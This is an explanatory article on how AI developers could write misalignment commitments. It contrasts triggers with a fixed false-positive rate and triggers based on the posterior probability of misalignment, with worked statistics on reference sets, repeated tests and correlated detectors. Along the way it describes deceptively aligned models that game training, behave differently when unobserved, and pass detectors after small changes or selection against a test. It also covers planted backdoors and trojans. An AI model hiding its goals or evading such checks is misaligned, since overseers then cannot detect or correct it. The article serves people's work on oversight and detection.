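# Fixed false-positive-rate and posterior-probability triggers for AI misalignment commitments

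## What is being promised, and what sets it off?

A misalignment commitment is a promise by an AI developer to act if one of its models shows signs of being misaligned. A misaligned model pursues goals that its developer did not intend, possibly while hiding them. The promised action can be an investigation, a restriction on who may use the model, or a pause in training or release. Nobody can observe a model's goals directly, so the developer has to rely on tests that are sometimes wrong, and the promise must state how much evidence is enough. It can do this by limiting how often the test may wrongly flag an aligned model, or by requiring the developer to act once the estimated probability of misalignment reaches a set level. These two rules need different information, and the same test result can trigger one and not the other.

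### If-then commitments

In September 2024 Holden Karnofsky, who had worked on the idea with the evaluation nonprofit METR, published a primer at the Carnegie Endowment on promises of this kind, called "if-then commitments". If an AI model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and will delay deployment or development until they are. Karnofsky calls X a tripwire capability, and his worked example is the ability to talk a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. A developer whose model can do this may deploy it only where a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice. It may store the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) only where terrorists would be very unlikely to get hold of them.

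Even this "if" needs numbers before anyone can apply it. Karnofsky suggests in his notes that the would-be attacker might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, and that a "substantial chance" of success might mean more than 10 percent. A decisive test would involve making the weapon, so developers run easier tests instead. It is reassuring when a model fails an easier test, but passing one is much weaker evidence that the model has the dangerous capability. A developer can allow for this with a buffer, acting when tests suggest that the capability is near, before it is clearly present.

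People who disagree about the danger can still agree on the promise, which is part of its appeal. Someone who thinks the capability will arrive next year can sign, expecting strong safeguards to follow soon. Someone who thinks it will never arrive can also sign, expecting the developer to run some evaluations and carry on.

### From capabilities to signs of misalignment

X is usually a capability, though the template doesn't require it to be. All six tripwires proposed in Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) are capabilities, covering weapons, cyber operations, persuasion and AI research. Misalignment appears on the "then" side, where one possible safeguard is a strong plan for avoiding, countering or detecting power-seeking by the model. Karnofsky adds that the science behind such a plan is young and that it is unclear when anyone could carry it out reliably.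 Developers' current policies also tie their safeguards and halting conditions to capability thresholds, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

When misalignment, rather than a dangerous capability, triggers a commitment, the developer has to judge different evidence. A model that guides a novice through a difficult laboratory task has more or less demonstrated the capability, unless it memorized the answer. Good behavior in a test is much weaker evidence about a model's goals, because a misaligned model that hides its goals would behave well too.

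Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, made an early proposal in this direction in 2022. He asked DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic to commit to looking for deceptive alignment in their models and to running experiments that might predict when it would appear. A deceptively aligned model looks aligned because it is gaming its training to serve some other goal. Hubinger wanted evidence that the model at first appeared aligned and that it kept up that appearance for an ulterior purpose. Researchers might catch the model behaving differently when oversight lapses, or find signs of deception with interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings.

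Hubinger deliberately kept the request small. The laboratories would not have to make the commitment public or legally binding, adopt any particular method, share their findings, or do anything beyond testing and monitoring. The proposal therefore names what to look for but sets no threshold and requires no response, so a laboratory could find quite worrying evidence and do nothing about it without breaking its promise. A threshold would also have been hard to write, because a model that isn't deceptive can still behave differently under reduced oversight. Hubinger had called such a change clear evidence of deception. When a reader replied in the comments that people act differently around their boss without deceiving anyone, he conceded that he had put the point too strongly.

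Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers* proposes that a developer who sees signs of misalignment look for the cause, rewind the later stages of training as far as necessary, and train again. Under its standard, a warning sign deserves a reaction when it leads well-informed experts to think the model is less well aligned than expected, or to see a "non-negligible chance of being severely misaligned". This is close to a probability threshold, but it gives no number, so "non-negligible" could mean one in a thousand to one expert and one in ten to another.

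Similar vagueness has already caused trouble with capabilities, where the evidence is easier to interpret. Anthropic (2026) reported that its preset capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky, who by then worked on Anthropic's policy, described enormous pressure to declare that models lacked the capabilities in question, since the opposite finding would have required a pause. He did not think the company's decisions had been unreasonable. But a developer will face the same kind of pressure over any part of a trigger it leaves to its own judgment, which is a reason to look closely at how the trigger works.

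### Scores, thresholds and errors

A detector is any procedure that gives a model a score for signs of misalignment. It could be a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity), an audit by people or by another AI system, or a set of behavioral tests. The threshold is the score at which the detector flags the model. A benign model is one without the misalignment that the detector is meant to find, and the detector has two rates that describe its behavior:

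- the false-positive rate, which is the share of benign models that it flags;
- the detection rate, which is the share of misaligned models that it flags.

Raising the threshold can lower the false-positive rate and the detection rate, but cannot raise either. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) measured this tradeoff in a related problem, detecting models that someone has deliberately trained further for harmful ends. With its full set of tools, an AI auditor caught 6.2 percent of these models when it was allowed no false positives. Allowing a false-positive rate of 1 percent raised this to 56.2 percent, and allowing 5 percent raised it only slightly further, to 60.1 percent.

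Suppose a detector gives benign models scores around 0 and misaligned models scores around 2, and that each group's scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. The groups overlap, so some benign models score above 2 and some misaligned models score below 0.

| Score | Benign models at or above it | Misaligned models at or above it | How many times likelier this exact score is from a misaligned model |
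|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 97.7% | 0.14 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 84.1% | 1 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 50% | 7.4 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 15.9% | 55 |

With the threshold at 2, for instance, the false-positive rate is 2.3 percent and the detection rate is 50 percent. Real detectors' scores may not follow bell curves, and the developer doesn't know either distribution in advance. To learn the benign one, the developer needs a reference set, a collection of benign models whose scores it can use to set or check the threshold. For the misaligned one, researchers mostly use planted models, which they deliberately train to have a hidden fault. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 language models with implanted hidden behaviors for testing auditing methods.

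### From a score to a probability

The last column of the table is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a result is if the model is misaligned than if it is benign. For the invented detector, it equals e^(2s − 2), where s is the score. At a score of 1, halfway between the two groups, the ratio is 1, so the result is no evidence either way.

A likelihood ratio is not yet a probability of misalignment. For that the developer also needs a prior, the probability that the model is misaligned before the detector's result is known. Bayes' rule combines the two into a posterior, the probability once the result is taken into account. The rule is shortest in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

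posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a different detector flags 80 percent of misaligned models and 5 percent of benign ones. The likelihood ratio of a flag is 80/5, or 16. If the prior probability of misalignment is 2 percent, the prior odds are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. A flag multiplies these odds by 16, giving 16 to 49, which is a probability of 16/65, or about 25 percent. Counting models gives the same result. Among 1,000 models, 20 would be misaligned and the detector would flag 16 of them; 980 would be benign and it would flag 49. About three in four flags would be false, so it is wrong to read a 5 percent false-positive rate as 95 percent confidence that a flagged model is misaligned, as people often do.

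It also matters whether the developer puts the flag or the exact score into the formula. For the invented detector with its threshold at 2, a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 22 (50 divided by 2.3), while a score of exactly 2 has a ratio of only 7.4. The flag's ratio is higher because the flagged group includes models that scored 3 or 4. A developer who knows the exact score but uses the flag's ratio will overstate the evidence that a model scoring just above the threshold is misaligned.

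### Testing a model and testing a transcript

All of these rates are calculated over models, whereas much of the work on detection calculates them over other units, usually transcripts, which are records of single conversations or tasks. For example, *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) reports that a guard model, which classifies text as safe or unsafe, caught 38.8 percent of misaligned cases on average at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. That figure is not directly comparable to the auditor's 56.2 percent, because the auditor's 1 percent is a share of benign models, while a guard model judges pieces of text.

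Converting a false-positive rate over transcripts into one over models requires knowing how the errors are distributed across models. Consider a monitor that wrongly flags 1 percent of transcripts from benign models, and a developer who reads 1,000 transcripts from each model and counts a model as flagged if any of its transcripts is. If the errors fall independently and evenly across models, practically every benign model gets flagged. If instead all the errors come from one benign model in a hundred, whose odd phrasing trips the monitor every time, the rate over transcripts is still 1 percent, but only 1 percent of benign models get flagged. Distinguishing these cases requires counting how many benign models get flagged, and a thousand transcripts from one model provide only one observation for that count.

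The same effect occurs outside AI safety. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two detectors of AI-written text on applicants' essays from before ChatGPT's release, which were in effect a reference set of human writing. The false-positive rates were higher per applicant than per essay because each applicant had submitted several essays, any of which could be wrongly flagged.

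A misaligned model might misbehave in only one transcript out of many thousands, so a clean sample is weak evidence that the model is aligned. A bad transcript can also mislead. Hubinger pointed out that when a prompt gets a model to play a deceptive character, the test measures the combination of model and prompt, and may not show that the model is deceptive on its own.

Some researchers do test whole models. In TrojAI, a program of the US intelligence community's research agency IARPA, teams built detectors for trojans, hidden behaviors that an attacker plants in a model and that a particular input activates. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) explains that the program concentrated on finished models because organizations often get models from elsewhere and cannot inspect the training data. One family of detectors looked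 for statistical anomalies in the weights without running the model. Another worked backward to find the input that would activate the trojan. A planted trojan is a narrower target than misalignment, but these detectors classify the model as a whole, which is what a misalignment commitment needs.

### The two triggers

A trigger is the stated condition that obliges the developer to act. With a fixed-rate trigger, the promise might read:

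> We will suspend and investigate a model if its score reaches a threshold we set so that at most 1 percent of benign models reach it.

With a posterior trigger, it might read:

> We will suspend and investigate a model if the probability that it is misaligned, given its score and everything else we know, is at least 20 percent.

The 1 percent and 20 percent figures are only illustrations, and they measure different things. The 1 percent is the share of benign models that would set off the trigger, and a developer can state it without estimating how common misalignment is. The 20 percent is the probability that the model under test is misaligned, and calculating it from a score requires a prior. This affects the broad agreement that made if-then commitments attractive. Two people who disagree about how likely misalignment is can still agree on whether a model's score has reached a fixed threshold.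 Under the posterior trigger, they can accept the same score and likelihood ratio but disagree about whether the developer has to act.

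## How does a trigger with a fixed false-positive rate work, and what does it need?

A developer that adopts a fixed-rate trigger chooses the false-positive rate first and accepts whatever detection rate comes with it. Many rules for flagging models could keep the false-positive rate at or below 1 percent, and some of them catch far more misaligned models than others. Finding the best one is known as the Neyman-Pearson problem, after the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who solved it in 1933. With α standing for the cap, it reads:

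maximize the detection rate, subject to false-positive rate ≤ α

In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Neyman and Pearson looked for "rules to govern our behaviour". People who follow such a rule will, in the long run, reject a true hypothesis no more than, say, once in a hundred times, but they won't learn whether any particular hypothesis is true. This suits a commitment quite well, because the developer can keep its promise to act on a score without first settling whether the model is misaligned.

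### Getting the most detection out of the cap

The solution, now called the Neyman-Pearson lemma, is to flag results in order of likelihood ratio, from highest to lowest, until the false-positive rate reaches the cap.

Benign models sometimes produce the same results as misaligned ones, so each result the developer flags raises both the false-positive rate and the detection rate. The likelihood ratio is the detection gained per unit of false positives, so the developer should flag the results with the highest ratios first, until the false-positive rate reaches the cap. Any different rule with the same false-positive rate must omit some results with ratios above the cutoff and flag others with ratios below it. Benign models produce the two groups of results equally often, but misaligned models produce the omitted results more often than the added ones, so the different rule has a lower detection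 rate.

For the invented detector, the likelihood ratio e^(2s − 2) rises with the score s, so flagging the highest ratios means flagging the highest scores. A 1 percent cap on false positives sets the threshold at 2.33, because 1 percent of benign models score above it. About 37 percent of misaligned models do. A rule that flags scores above 2.58 or below −2.58 also flags 1 percent of benign models but catches only 28 percent of misaligned ones, because half of its false positives come from low scores, which misaligned models almost never get.

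If a detector gives only coarse scores, no threshold may match the cap exactly. Suppose the cap is 1 percent and an auditor rates models from 1 to 10, giving 0.4 percent of benign models a 10 and another 1.6 percent a 9. *Neyman-Pearson Classification under High-Dimensional Settings* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2015) sets out the full form of the Neyman-Pearson lemma, under which the developer would flag every 10 and a random three-eighths of the 9s. Few developers would want to let chance decide whether to suspend a model, so they would more likely flag only the 10s and leave part of the cap unused.

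The lemma also assumes that the developer knows how misaligned models score. Neyman and Pearson showed that the best threshold sometimes doesn't depend on the details. If misaligned models averaged 1 or 3 on the invented detector instead of 2, the best threshold would still be 2.33, and only the detection rate would change, to 9 or 75 percent. But no single rule is best when misaligned models might score either above or below benign ones. A misaligned model that overdid its imitation of good behavior might score lower than a benign model, and a threshold on high scores would miss it.

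### Setting the threshold from a sample

In practice the developer has only a reference set to work from. If it picks a threshold that at most 1 percent of the reference models exceed, the false-positive rate on the whole population may still be higher than 1 percent. By chance, a sample's highest scores are sometimes a little lower than is typical, and a threshold fitted to them is then too low. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tested this approach with a cap of 5 percent, using the same two bell curves as the invented detector. They generated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 cases each, about half of them benign, and in each one picked the lowest threshold that met the cap on the sample. Only about half of these thresholds met the cap on the whole population. Cross-validation, which here meant averaging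 the false-positive rate over five parts of the benign data, did no better.

Their remedy is to leave a margin and to calculate how large it has to be. Applied to AI models, it goes like this:

1. The developer splits its benign models into two parts. It uses one part, along with any misaligned examples, to build the detector. The other part, with n models, becomes the reference set.
2. It freezes the detector, scores the n reference models and sorts the scores from lowest to highest.
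3. For each rank k, it calculates the largest chance that a threshold at the kth lowest score has a true false-positive rate above α. This is v(k), the sum of C(n, j) × (1 − α)^j × α^(n − j) for j from k to n, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j models out of n.
4. It chooses the smallest k for which v(k) is no more than a tolerance δ, such as 5 percent, and flags any later model that scores above the kth score.

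The formula in step 3 comes from comparing the developer's threshold with the ideal one, which is the score that exactly a share α of all benign models exceed. The developer's threshold, the kth lowest reference score, is too low only if it falls below the ideal one, which happens when at least k of the n reference scores do. Each score falls below the ideal threshold with probability 1 − α, independently of the others, so the number that do has the same distribution as the number of heads in n tosses of a weighted coin. The calculation doesn't depend on the shape of the score distribution, so the developer doesn't have to assume a bell curve.

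With 100 reference models and a 5 percent cap, the chances are as follows.

| Threshold set at | Reference models above it | Chance that the true false-positive rate exceeds 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 0 | 0.6% |
| Second highest | 1 | 3.7% |
| Third highest | 2 | 11.8% |
| Sixth highest | 5 | 61.6% |

If a developer set the threshold so that the false-positive rate in the sample equaled the cap, five of the 100 reference models would score above the threshold, and the developer would probably break its promise. With a tolerance of 5 percent, the order-statistic rule (an order statistic is a score identified by its rank) allows only one model above the threshold.

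### How many benign models it takes

The highest reference score is the safest threshold that the rule can choose. The chance that even this threshold is too low is (1 − α)^n, the probability that all n reference models fall below the ideal one. If that chance is greater than δ, no rank will do and the developer needs more models. Setting (1 − α)^n ≤ δ and taking logarithms gives the smallest workable reference set:

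n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

| Cap on the false-positive rate | Benign models needed for 90% confidence | For 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 |

The confidence level is 1 − δ. Tong and colleagues use a 5 percent cap and 95 percent confidence by default. *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defaults to 10 percent and 90 percent, which takes only 22 benign cases. When the cap is small, making it ten times stricter takes about ten times as many models. Enough cases are fairly easy to collect when they are emails or patients, but here each case is a whole AI model.

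Having only the minimum number of reference models also lowers the detection rate. With 299 reference models and a 1 percent cap, the threshold has to be the highest of the 299 benign scores, so one unusual model can determine it. On the invented detector, this threshold would typically be near 2.83 and catch about 20 percent of misaligned models, compared with 37 percent at the ideal threshold. With 3,000 reference models, the developer could use the 21st-highest score and would typically catch about 32 percent.

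Zhao and colleagues also set their thresholds with order statistics, and they tested the method on real data about neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer. They wanted to label no more than 5 percent of high-risk tumors as low-risk. Their classifier mislabeled 3.8 percent of the high-risk tumors, while three standard methods mislabeled 31 to 60 percent. But it also labeled 76 percent of the low-risk tumors as high-risk, more than any of the standard methods did. They had only 41 high-risk tumors to train on, so a developer with a few dozen benign models would probably see a similar tradeoff.

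A developer willing to assume more can avoid the minimum sample size. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, describe a lung cancer data set with 31 patients in the class they want to protect, too few for the order-statistic rule, which would need 59. Their alternative assumes that the measurements follow bell curves and calculates the threshold from the estimated averages and spreads, which works with any number of patients. But a 1 percent cap depends on the far tail of the benign distribution, and a few dozen models provide almost no information about whether that tail follows a bell curve.

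The same equation also answers a question in the other direction. Suppose the developer has already fixed a threshold, and none of n benign models sets off an alarm. Solving (1 − α)^n = 0.05 for α gives the highest false-positive rate that is still compatible with this result at 95 percent confidence:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a trigger raises no false alarms on 20 benign models, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its false-positive rate is about 14 percent. The limit falls to just under 3 percent with 100 models and to 1 percent with 299. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, give surgeons a quick approximation: when a complication has not yet occurred in n patients, and n is above 30, the upper limit of the risk is about 3/n. A developer that reports no false alarms on 20 benign models has therefore not come close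 to showing that its false-positive rate is below 1 percent.

### What the developer has to supply

A fixed-rate trigger takes three inputs:

- **A frozen detector.** The developer must stop adjusting the detector before it scores the reference set. Suppose it tries ten detectors, each with a true false-positive rate of 5 percent, on 59 benign models and keeps one that raises no alarms. If the detectors' errors are independent, there is a 39 percent chance that at least one of them will look this good by luck.
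- **A reference set.** The benign models must be independent of one another and must come from the same population as the benign models that the developer will test later. Tong and colleagues name this requirement as a limitation of their method. For AI models it is a demanding one, since 299 slightly different versions of one model may all share the same quirk and amount to far fewer than 299 observations.
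- **A cap, with a confidence level.** Statistics cannot supply these. Neyman and Pearson compared the choice to deciding how many judges' votes should convict a prisoner, which depends on how bad it is to punish the innocent and to free the guilty.

A developer could instead weight each kind of error by how bad it is and minimize the weighted total. Feng, Zhou and Tong (2020) point out in *Imbalanced classification* that in most applications these weights are unknown and experts cannot easily provide them. A developer that caps the false-positive rate doesn't need to specify the weights, though it still judges which error is worse when it picks a cap of 1 percent over 5 percent.

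The trigger does not need a prior. The formula for v(k) uses the size of the reference set, the rank and the cap, but not how common misalignment is. A second paper by Neyman and Pearson, *The testing of statistical hypotheses in relation to probabilities a priori* (1933), examines which conclusions from data hold whatever the prior is, and a limit on the false-positive rate is one such conclusion. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) illustrates this with two bell curves like the invented detector's. With a 5 percent cap, the threshold stays at 1.65 however common each class is. A rule that minimizes the total number of errors would lower its threshold to 0.65 if misaligned models were twice as common as benign ones, and would then flag 25.7 percent of the benign models.

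The guarantee doesn't require any misaligned examples either, which helps when nobody is sure of having one. But it doesn't limit how many misaligned models the detector misses. A detector that gave every model a random number would satisfy a 1 percent cap and catch only 1 percent of misaligned models, and one that never fires satisfies any cap. To find a detector worth using, the developer needs misaligned examples or planted models. According to Tong and colleagues, using more examples of both classes to build the detector will reduce misses without changing the control of false positives.

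A reference set can also contain undetected misaligned models. These tend to have high scores, so they push the threshold up. The false-positive rate stays under the cap, but the detector misses more misaligned models. If three of the 299 reference models were misaligned, the typical detection rate on the invented detector would fall from about 20 percent to 13 percent. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) studies data with wrong labels, finds the original rule too conservative in the same way, and offers an adjusted rule that picks a lower threshold. A developer could safely lower its threshold only if it had some idea of how many reference models were mislabeled, which is close to needing a prior.

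A fixed-rate trigger for misalignment may cap the wrong error. It protects the developer from needless suspensions but sets no limit on how many misaligned models get through. In the medical examples, the cap is on how often a classifier misses the disease, because that is considered the worse mistake. *HNPclassifier*, a software package from 2026, extends the order-statistic rule to several classes ranked by severity and limits how often a severe case is put into a milder class. The same mathematics could cap missed misalignment, but a developer that wanted to keep its misses to 5 percent would need at least 59 misaligned models of the kind it was worried about. Planted models could make up the shortfall only if they resembled real misaligned models.

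### Testing more than once

The developer will probably run more than the single test considered so far, either by running the detector on many checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) or by running several detectors on each model. If 20 tests of benign models are independent and each has a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18 percent. With a test every week for a year, that chance rises to about 41 percent.

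Whether this breaks the promise depends on what the developer tested. If it tested 20 unrelated models once each, it still flags 1 percent of benign models, as promised, and has to accept that it will occasionally suspend one for no reason. But if it tested one model 20 times and any alarm counts, it could flag 18 percent of benign models instead of the promised 1 percent.

The simplest fix is the Bonferroni correction, in which the developer divides the cap by the number of tests. For 20 tests and an overall cap of 1 percent, each test gets a cap of 0.05 percent. This works because the chance of at least one false positive is never greater than the sum of the chances for each test, whether or not the tests are independent.

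However, the correction lowers the detection rate and requires a larger reference set. On the invented detector, it raises the threshold from 2.33 to 3.29, which cuts the detection rate of a single test from 37 percent to about 10 percent. The smallest reference set for 95 percent confidence grows from 299 models to 5,990.

Repeated tests can make up for some of the lost detection if a misaligned model's score varies between tests. If its scores were independent, the model would have an 87 percent chance of setting off at least one of the 20 corrected tests, but the chance would stay at 10 percent if it got the same score every time. Real models presumably fall in between, and a misaligned model that evades a detector in one test will probably evade it in the next.

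The developer can often do better than Bonferroni by treating the 20 tests as one. It runs all 20 on every reference model, keeps each model's highest score, and applies the order-statistic rule to those scores. A benign model that trips the detector on all 20 tests then counts as one false alarm, and 299 reference models are enough again. This requires 5,980 test runs, but running more tests should be much easier than finding thousands more benign models.

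Both methods require the developer to know in advance how many tests it will run, and it may not know this if it plans to monitor a model for as long as people use it. It could allot half of the 1 percent to the first year, a quarter to the second and so on, so that the total never exceeds the cap, but the threshold would have to keep rising. Otherwise, it needs a test that stays valid no matter when the developer stops testing.

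## How does a trigger based on the probability of misalignment work, and what does it need?

With a posterior trigger, the developer doesn't have to correct for the number of tests. Each result raises or lowers the probability that the model is misaligned, and the developer acts once that probability reaches the promised level, however many tests that takes. But the developer must count every result, including the reassuring ones. The developer also needs more information than a fixed-rate trigger requires: a definition of "misaligned", a prior, the scores to expect from benign models and from misaligned ones, how much different findings overlap, and a probability at which to act.

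### Turning a score into a posterior

Suppose a model scores 2.5 on the invented detector, on which benign models average 0 and misaligned models average 2. The likelihood ratio is e^(2 × 2.5 − 2), or about 20. If the developer's prior probability of misalignment is 5 percent, the prior odds are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Multiplying these odds by 20 gives 20 to 19, a probability of about 51 percent, so a developer that has promised to act at 20 percent must act.

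With the same 5 percent prior, other scores give these posteriors.

| Score | Likelihood ratio | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.7% |
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 1.78 | 4.75 | 20% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 28% |
| 2.5 | 20 | 51% |
| 3 | 55 | 74% |

As long as the prior stays at 5 percent, a promise to act when the probability of misalignment reaches 20 percent is the same as a promise to act on any score of 1.78 or more. About 4 percent of benign models and 59 percent of misaligned ones score that high. A different prior would change this score threshold.

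Some detectors report a percentage that is easy to mistake for the posterior. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) discusses a detector of AI-written text that gives a student's essay a score of 98 percent. In the paper's worked example, an AI wrote only about 16 percent of the essays that test positive. A detector's percentage depends on the mix of cases its makers used to calibrate it, which may be very different from the mix it is later used on.

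If the developer knows that mix, it can correct for it. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) notes that when an ideal classifier learns from equal numbers of examples from two classes, its output odds equal the likelihood ratio. If a detector trained on equal numbers of planted and benign models outputs 98 percent, then at best the likelihood ratio is 98 to 2, or 49. With a 5 percent prior, the posterior is 72 percent.

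### When a second finding repeats the first

Suppose an audit of the same model then finds a suspicious behavior that 50 percent of misaligned models show and 10 percent of benign ones do, a likelihood ratio of 5. If the audit is independent of the detector, the odds rise from 20:19 to 100:19, and the posterior is about 84 percent. If the auditor has only redescribed what the detector already picked up, the posterior stays at 51 percent. A developer that had promised to pause at 75 percent would have to pause only if the audit was independent.

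The general rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × ratio for the first finding × ratio for the second, given the first

For the last term, the developer has to compare misaligned and benign models that have already scored 2.5. The same quirk may produce a positive result on both tests, so the suspicious behavior could be more common among these benign models than among benign models in general. The results below assume that half of the misaligned models still show the suspicious behavior.

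| Benign models scoring 2.5 that also show the behavior | Ratio for the second finding | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 84% |
| 25% | 2 | 68% |
| 50% | 1 | 51% |

The developer can't work out the overlap between two tests from their individual error rates. Tests that each flag 5 percent of benign models might flag the same 5 percent or entirely different ones. To find out, the developer has to run both tests on the same models and look at benign and misaligned models separately, because any two good detectors will agree fairly often when both respond to misalignment.

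*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measures this kind of overlap among AI judges, which are language models that choose the better of two responses. It tests ten judges, made from five openly available models with two prompts each, and finds an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. It converts this into an effective number of judges, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. By this measure, the ten judges provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones.

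Even a correlation of 0.21 between scores can change a posterior a great deal. Suppose ten versions of the invented detector each give a model a score of 1.3, which has a likelihood ratio of only 1.8. If the scores are independent, the combined ratio is e^6, or about 400, and a 5 percent prior becomes a posterior of more than 95 percent. If every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.21 among benign models and among misaligned ones, the exponent is divided by 2.85, so the combined ratio is about 8 and the posterior is 30 percent.

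Judges' errors were still correlated when the judges were better or came from different companies. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. These figures don't carry over directly to detecting misaligned models, which is a different task from judging responses, but they do make it risky to assume, without checking, that an audit by another company's model is independent evidence.

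A developer can also create overlap by how it builds its tests. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) compares several tests on the same runs of AI agents. A monitor trained on the verdicts of a pass/fail check disagreed with that check on 20 percent of runs, whereas independent verdicts would have disagreed on 50 percent. A rule checker disagreed with the same check on 47 percent, which is close to independence. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) ran five detectors of unfaithful reasoning on 12,004 cases and found that two of them had a correlation of 0.94. It suggests merging those two. A developer that treated them as separate findings would count nearly the same evidence twice.

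### What counts as misaligned, and to whom

The posterior is the probability of whatever the developer has defined as misalignment, which is hard to define even for a single piece of behavior. As the essay *misalignment classifiers* points out, one model may fail a test of dangerous capabilities by mistake while another fails it on purpose.

The probability can depend heavily on how misalignment is defined. *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a summary of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, describes how the company rates several kinds of misalignment separately. It rates the probability of known, less severe kinds as high, because it has seen examples, and the probability of severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects a model's behavior across the board as very low. A posterior trigger that used only the word "misaligned" could therefore fire immediately or almost never, depending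 on which kind was meant, even if everyone agreed about the evidence.

The commitment also has to specify whose prior it uses. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) argues that anyone evaluating an AI agent should use the uncertainty of the agent's designer or of a third party, not the agent's own beliefs, because those are part of what is being evaluated. That leaves a choice between the designer's prior and a third party's, which may differ.

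The scores of misaligned models matter much more here than under a fixed-rate trigger, where they don't affect the threshold. If misaligned models averaged 1 on the invented detector instead of 2, the likelihood ratio of a score of 2.5 would fall from 20 to 7.4, and the posterior from 51 to 28 percent. If a developer takes these scores from models with planted misalignment, they will depend on how researchers made the models. *How to train your model organism* (2026) used an AI auditor to examine 163 models with planted biases. Among those with a gender bias, one of the auditor's tools revealed less of the bias in models that had kept more of the original model's chat quality.

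### Where the action level comes from

If the developer suspends a model whose probability of being misaligned is p, it has acted wrongly with probability 1 − p. If it does nothing, it has failed to act with probability p. Suspending the model has the lower expected cost when

(1 − p) × cost of acting wrongly < p × cost of failing to act

which rearranges to

p > cost of acting wrongly / (cost of acting wrongly + cost of failing to act)

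*Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026) derives the same formula for the decision to treat a patient and calls it a standard result. The level should be 20 percent if failing to act is four times as bad as a needless suspension, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. If the two errors are equally bad, the level should be 50 percent. A developer that judges its detector by accuracy, the share of models it classifies correctly, is assuming that they are equally bad. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of the three machine-learning conferences they surveyed.

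Each response has different downsides, so each needs its own probability threshold. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of doctors who treat malaria even when it isn't very probable, because it kills quickly, but want to be nearly certain before starting chemotherapy. Similarly, a developer might investigate when the probability of misalignment reaches 2 percent but pause training only when it reaches 40 percent.

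Only the harm that acting would have prevented counts against failing to act. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the probability level for acting as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Suppose a misaligned model would do eight times as much damage as a needless suspension. The level would be 11 percent if the suspension prevented all of the model's damage, and 20 percent if it prevented only half.

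Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting an outcome twice, once in the definition of the disease and again in the harms. Suppose one in ten models with unintended goals would cause a disaster 100 times as harmful as a needless suspension, and that suspending the model would prevent it. If "misaligned" means having unintended goals, a miss is on average 10 times as harmful as a needless suspension, and the trigger level should be about 9 percent. If it means "would cause a disaster", a miss is 100 times as harmful, and the level should be about 1 percent. A developer that estimated the probability of unintended goals but used the full harm of the disaster would act far too early.

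Setting the right level helps little if the probabilities are wrong. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) describes a medical screening problem where a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, so the level for flagging a patient is one third. In its example, an overconfident model gives a probability of 23 percent to patients whose real risk is 40 percent, and so fails to flag them.

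### How the model came to pass the test

A likelihood ratio can also stop being correct once the developer uses the test to shape the model. In an example from Matt MacDermott, an AI safety researcher, a developer has a list of ideas for training aligned AI, but only 10 percent of them produce an aligned model. The developer also has a test that 90 percent of aligned models pass and 90 percent of misaligned models fail. A misaligned model that fails the test would pass after a tiny change to its weights.

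Suppose the developer picks an idea at random, trains a model, discards it if it fails the test, and repeats this until one passes. Bayes' rule then applies directly. Out of 1,000 models, 100 would be aligned and 900 misaligned, and 90 from each group would pass, so a model that passes has a 50 percent chance of being aligned.

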